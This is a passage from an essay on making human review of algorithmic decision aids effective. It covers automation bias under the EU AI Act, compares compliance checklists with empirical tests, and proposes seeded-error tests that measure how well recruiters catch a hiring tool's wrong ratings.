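The premises about accuracy are all true in some workplaces, such as Allegheny's hotline. The situation is similar for a specialist doctor who is better than the aid at a particular diagnosis. In such jobs there is good reason to think that human involvement prevents mistakes, though not necessarily that it makes decisions fairer. Checking fairness requires comparing decisions across many people and many reviewers.

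This case is much harder to make for a recruiter who has little time and is less accurate than the tool, or for a judge who has only the information the tool used. The argument gives no support to an organisation that knowingly adopts a discriminatory aid and relies on its staff to correct it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had the chance to correct such an aid and did not.

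The arguments for human involvement based on a hearing and accountability apply more widely, because they hold even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the aid. They require her to consider the case, listen to the person affected, give her own reasons and be able to change the result.

These reasons can conflict with accuracy. Suppose an aid would decide 90 of 100 cases correctly on its own and 88 with a conscientious reviewer. With the reviewer, two more people get the wrong decision, but all 100 have someone who considered their case and can answer for it. That trade-off may be justified in child custody decisions, where the parents have a great deal to explain and a strong claim to be heard. It is harder to justify for a cancer scan, where most patients would rather have the correct diagnosis.

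## What rules based on the evidence would require

A recruiter can meet most of the current legal criteria and still miss most of a tool's mistakes. The criteria cover whether she has authority and training, acts before the decision takes effect, and considers the relevant data. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London Councils, summarises a recent Austrian ruling on what keeps a decision from being solely automated. The court gave weight to similar factors: training advisers in independent assessment, routine human scrutiny of results, record keeping, discussing outcomes with the people affected, and a right to independent review. An organisation could do all of this while its advisers missed most of the system's errors.

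Ordinary records don't show whether people check the system's ratings, because a careful recruiter and a colleague who opens no files can have the same override record. To tell them apart, somebody has to show both of them a wrong rating and see what they do.

### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organisation complies with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that the reviewer has been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, reviewers would oversee the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed and corrected wrong outputs.

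A checklist is inexpensive and can expose some failures. An organisation doesn't need an experiment to show that a review is useless if the reviewer cannot change the rating. But oversight can pass a checklist and still not work. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. Tests avoid this problem, but they require people who know how to run experiments, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests when the software or the staff change.

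They suggest combining checklists with testing, for example by testing when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would miss some of the worst cases. The manager who glances at candidates marked red before rejecting them has authority and training, so an auditor could tick both boxes and never run the test.

Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing, and show by experiment that its planned form of oversight works, before adopting it. An agency that has already paid for a system and reorganised its staff around it has a strong reason to interpret doubtful results generously. The evidence would soon go out of date, because suppliers update their models, experienced staff leave, and those who stay may check less carefully after a year without finding a mistake. The agency would therefore have to repeat the test while it uses the system.

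### Whether the law can forbid automation bias

Article 14 requires suppliers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that suppliers will think a warning in the instructions is enough. In their view, Article 14 demands more, because it requires effective oversight, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour doesn't provide that.

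However, the supplier controls only some of the causes. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the employer decides how many files a recruiter gets, which affects how tired she is by the end of the day, and whether anyone asks her to account for her decisions. Article 26, which covers employers, does not mention automation bias, though Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read the duty into that article too. A clearer law would give each duty to whoever controls the cause it addresses.

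The bias is also hard to prove. If a recruiter accepts one wrong red rating, she may have followed the tool or reached the same conclusion herself. A court would need to see many decisions to tell which, and recreating the process as an experiment would probably take too long and cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and the records. An expert can safely conclude that nobody read the files if a log shows 150 rejections in ten minutes, or four seconds each. She can conclude much less from a log showing five minutes each, because people sometimes look at the right evidence and still follow wrong advice.

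Sometimes people cannot agree on what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a supplier that promises its tool will select every group at a rate of at least 80% of the most successful group's. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An employer might reasonably see no unfairness in such small numbers, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the supplier's formula. It would therefore be hard to show that a recruiter who let this result stand had trusted the tool too much.

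A law aimed only at automation bias could make decisions worse. Suppliers could protect themselves by designing tools that encourage reviewers to override them, and some overrides would harm the people concerned. Laux and Ruschemeier think the AI Act may reflect a deliberate preference for human error over undue deference to machines. That preference is defensible when a needless override means an extra interview, but much harder to defend when it means that a judge jails a defendant whom the tool correctly rated as low risk.

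The law can regulate the conditions that encourage the bias and require organisations to measure both kinds of mistake, even though it can't order people to be unbiased. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that empirical testing could become the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system.

### Oversight beyond the single case

The principle that democratic theorists call institutionalised distrust suits human review well. Democracies use juries of twelve, fixed terms of office and courts of appeal partly because any one person may be incompetent or dishonest. A rule built on this principle would assume that some reviewers will be tired, poorly trained or under pressure, and would make sure that somebody notices when they are.

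The same distrust should apply to whoever checks the reviewers. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator could require companies to change auditors every few years. The drawback is that each new auditor would have to learn the system from the beginning.

The AI Act already contains one rule of this kind. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. Separate confirmation matters because pairs who shared an aid in the flight experiment did little better than people working alone.

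*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that effective oversight often needs at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report about one patient. Systemic oversight looks for patterns over days or weeks and changes the system or the way people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces the organisation's legal and contractual duties.

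In hiring, a recruiter might notice that the tool has misread a candidate's foreign degree and move the candidate to the interview list. Someone responsible for the tool would collect such corrections, find 14 more for the same fault and get the supplier to fix it. A compliance officer could suspend the tool until it was fixed.

Some problems are visible only across many cases. A recruiter who sees three women selected out of ten can't tell whether the tool is unfair, but a colleague with the results of 5,000 applications may be able to. Current rules on meaningful involvement focus on the person who handles the case. A better rule would also require employers to send every override, with its reason, to a named person who has authority over the tool and must reply.

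Gaube and colleagues developed their framework at a research seminar and tried it out by documenting oversight in four fields. In hiring, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They did not measure whether people working within the framework catch more errors, and they list evaluating oversight among the unsolved problems.

### Four duties for employers

Rules could require reviewers to record a judgement before they see the system's advice. Experiments on forced reflection suggest that this reduces over-reliance, but also takes more time and leads reviewers to reject more correct advice. The record would also let the employer compare each reviewer's initial judgement with the final one.

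To limit the extra work, a law might require first judgements only for red ratings, but the dashboard would still have to hide the same share of every colour. If it hid only red ratings, recruiters would soon learn that a missing colour meant red. An employer could hide half of all ratings at random, so that a recruiter decided 100 of every 200 applications without the tool. Because chance alone would determine which ratings were hidden, comparing her decisions with and without them would also show how strongly the ratings influence her.

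Reviewers need enough time to weigh the evidence, and Gaube and colleagues include too little time among the things that stop people from noticing warning signs. Regulating the workload would protect that time better than an on-screen countdown that enforces a minimum per case, because a recruiter can do something else until the countdown ends. The employer could time how long a careful reading takes without the tool and staff the job accordingly. If the careful reading would take more than two days and the employer schedules only one day, a regulator can see before anyone starts that the review won't be meaningful.

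Feedback on outcomes would let reviewers learn when the aid is wrong. In hiring, employers would have to interview some rejected candidates to obtain it. In the earlier example, 36 of the 180 candidates with red ratings are suitable. An employer that interviewed nine of the 180 at random would find about two suitable people on average, with a 13% chance of finding none. It would have to do this for several vacancies before it learned much. Courts can't release high-risk defendants at random, so a duty to provide this feedback would be impossible to meet for some decisions.

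The evidence for protecting reviewers who disagree is indirect. Kentucky's judges released more defendants once a new law protected them from blame, and Allegheny County's workers felt pressure over how often they disagreed with the model. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting an AI system's output quickly. But no study has randomly assigned protection to reviewers, so it is unclear how much it would help.

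Protecting recruiters who override automated ratings would at least be inexpensive. A law could forbid employers to punish a reasoned override made in good faith, even if it proves mistaken, and require the same paperwork for agreeing with a rating as for disagreeing. It should also ban targets for the number of overrides. Employers would still need to act against a recruiter who overrides ratings out of prejudice, so somebody should compare each recruiter's overrides for different groups of candidates.

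### How far laboratory results carry over

Most of the support for these duties comes from experiments on people who don't make such decisions for a living. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined the tasks that researchers give people and how well those tasks match real uses. They argue that the field has largely overlooked the need for realistic decisions. Few experiments involve hiring decisions, so lawmakers concerned with hiring have especially little evidence to draw on.

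Low stakes may make people in experiments look more careless than professionals. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) tested this with online workers who had to spot fake reviews, and increased the pressure by using people's dislike of losing money they could have earned. It reports that people used the AI's advice more appropriately when the stakes were high, whether or not they saw an explanation.

Recruiters won't necessarily be more careful than the online workers in experiments. A wrong rejection has high stakes for the candidate, but the recruiter will probably never find out that it was wrong. Experiments also last only minutes or hours, and in many of them the advice is wrong a quarter or even half of the time, which gives people a reason to stay alert. A recruiter may use a tool for years and find it wrong in one case out of 50.

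Findings that also appeared among professionals doing familiar work are the most likely to carry over. Radiologists, pilots and clinicians all followed some wrong advice that they had the evidence or skill to reject. The exact numbers are much less likely to carry over, so a lawmaker shouldn't assume that a forced pause will reduce over-reliance among caseworkers by as much as it did among people choosing low-carbohydrate ingredients. Raees and colleagues also found that engaging people with the advice has a drawback, which an employer can measure only with its own staff and cases. The law should therefore require organisations to test their own reviewers.

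### A test with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong output that an employer places among real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. Suppose a recruiter handles 3,000 applications a year, including 120 fictitious ones that all carry a red rating. Sixty of those ratings are wrong because the candidates clearly meet the written requirements for the job, and the other 60 are right because the candidates clearly don't. The recruiter overrides a rating by inviting the candidate to an interview.

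| Invented applications | Number | Overrides by the recruiter | Overrides by her colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable, wrongly marked red | 60 | 42 | 42 |
| Unsuitable, rightly marked red | 60 | 6 | 42 |

detection rate = wrong ratings overridden ÷ all wrong ratings in the test

false-alarm rate = right ratings overridden ÷ all right ratings in the test

Both people have a detection rate of 42/60, or 70%. The recruiter's false-alarm rate is 6/60, or 10%, while her colleague's is 70%. He distrusts the tool and invites most red candidates whatever their applications say, so he can't tell its right ratings from its wrong ones. Their employer needs both rates, because the detection rate alone would rank the two equally and the false-alarm rate alone would give the best score to someone who never overrode the tool.

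Sixty errors are only a sample of those she might meet. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 80% for her detection rate, and from about 5% to 20% for her false-alarm rate. If a regulator wanted good evidence that she catches at least 60% of such errors, she would have to catch 44 of the 60, because with 42 the lower end of the interval is below 60%.

The two rates also show whether her review reduces the total number of mistakes. If 36 of 180 red ratings are wrong, she will correct about 25 of them and invite about 14 unsuitable candidates. If only 2% are wrong, she will correct two or three and invite about 18 unsuitable candidates. At these rates, her review reduces mistakes only if more than one red rating in eight is wrong, because at one in eight the mistakes she corrects (0.7 × ⅛) equal those she adds (0.1 × ⅞). An employer may still want her review below that point, because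 an unnecessary interview takes some of the employer's time, while a wrong rejection deprives a candidate of the chance of a job.

The test is fair only if a reviewer could find the seeded errors. Several experienced recruiters could judge each invented application against the written requirements without seeing the rating, and the employer would use only the applications on which they all agreed. The errors should also vary. Some might be simple, such as a misread date, while others might involve a good answer in an unusual style. Real errors will include borderline cases of the kind excluded from the test, so the reviewer's detection rate at work will probably be lower than 70%.

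It will also be lower if the employer gives her all 120 applications in one morning and half the ratings are wrong, because she will soon realise she should look closely. If the 60 seeded errors are spread over the year, they make up 2% of her files, which is closer to the conditions in which people stop paying attention.

A test with seeded errors can't measure whether a reviewer would catch errors that nothing in the file reveals. For example, nobody can write a fair seeded error that requires a judge to know who will reoffend. If the judge sees only the record that the risk tool used, a court shouldn't claim that the judge's review protects defendants from the tool's wrong predictions.

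Seeded errors also provide the feedback that hiring lacks. After the recruiter makes a decision about an invented candidate, the system can show her any error she missed. If most of her colleagues missed the same error, the employer should look for the cause first in the tool, the screen and the workload. Punishing her for a fault in the job's design would teach her colleagues to hide their mistakes.

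### Keeping seeded errors away from real people

An employer should never put a false rating on a real applicant's file. If the recruiter missed it, the test would cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Invented applicants avoid this risk, but if a recruiter can invite only ten people, an invented applicant who is invited takes a real candidate's place.

To prevent this, the system could keep a hidden list of the invented files and hold all decisions until the end of the day. Before sending any letters, it would remove the invented ones and offer their interview places to the next real candidates. The employer should also keep invented files out of its hiring statistics and any data the supplier uses to retrain the tool.

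Even this would be too risky for a child-protection hotline, where a false report could take a screener away from a real child. The county could instead test screeners in a copy of the system, using closed cases with the names removed, while other staff cover the phones. The screeners would know they were being tested and would probably do better than usual, so the county should treat the result as the best they can do.

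### Cost, gaming and small employers

At five minutes each, 120 invented applications would take the recruiter ten hours a year, or 4% of the 250 hours she spends on 3,000 files. Writing the applications would cost more at first, but many recruiters could share one set. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that standard tests could lower the cost of assessing automation bias if researchers develop them. A supplier could pay for a shared set, but an independent body should write it, because the supplier would benefit from errors that are easy to spot.

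Reviewers may try to game the test. Overriding everything won't work, since it raises the false-alarm rate, but a recruiter might learn to recognise the invented files and read only those carefully. The employer could detect this from her reading times if she spent six minutes on invented files and 40 seconds on real ones. The employer would also have to replace the invented files regularly and make them as untidy as real applications.

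Employers have more to gain from cheating than reviewers do. They could test only their best staff, or repeat the test and report only a good result. A regulator could require them to register each test and its pass mark in advance, and could occasionally add files of its own. Setting the pass mark beforehand also addresses the worry that an organisation will later call any result good enough.

A small employer can't run this test alone. If a company receives 80 applications a year, 60 seeded errors would nearly double its manager's work. Twenty would be more practical, but if she caught 14 of them, the interval would run from about 48% to 85%, too wide to be much use. Small companies that use the same tool could pool their results, perhaps through a trade association. This would show how well managers in such companies catch the tool's errors, though not how well any one of them does. Langer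 and colleagues warn that uncertainty about compliance could put small businesses off using AI at all. This company might lose little by going without it, since its manager could read all 80 applications herself in less than seven hours.

### Admitting that the decision is automated

An organisation that can't show that its reviewers catch errors could stop claiming that they do, tell people that software made the decision, and give them every safeguard the law provides. The law would let organisations choose between tested human review and openly automated decisions, but they could no longer use untested review to avoid the safeguards.

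UK law already makes the second option easier. As Shoosmiths explain, the 2025 Act gives organisations that don't use sensitive data much less reason to involve a human before the decision. The firm adds that the duty to explain the system's logic clearly may discourage organisations from automating more. In the EU, Article 22 still limits this option.

Candidates would lose little if fewer recruiters read applications, because the manager who glances at red ratings does very little for them now. Suppose 120 candidates receive red ratings and 12 of them ask for a human review. Spending 20 minutes on each of those 12 would take her four hours, while spending five minutes on each of the 120 would take ten. The 12 would get a more careful review and a chance to explain themselves.

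The other 108 get no human review, and some of them will have been wrongly rejected, so the safeguards should not depend only on complaints. The employer could let applicants request a review with one click in the rejection letter, and have someone read a random sample of the remaining rejections without seeing the rating. If the sample contained many mistakes of one kind, the employer would have to reopen all similar cases. It should also use seeded errors to test the people who review complaints, since they can be just as inclined to agree with the software.

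Openly automating a decision is a poor choice when a later review can't undo the harm. A candidate who is wrongly rejected can still have an interview if his complaint succeeds within a week. But a review can't give a defendant back a week spent in jail, or undo harm to a child whom software wrongly left in danger. Such cases need someone who can catch the mistake before the decision takes effect.
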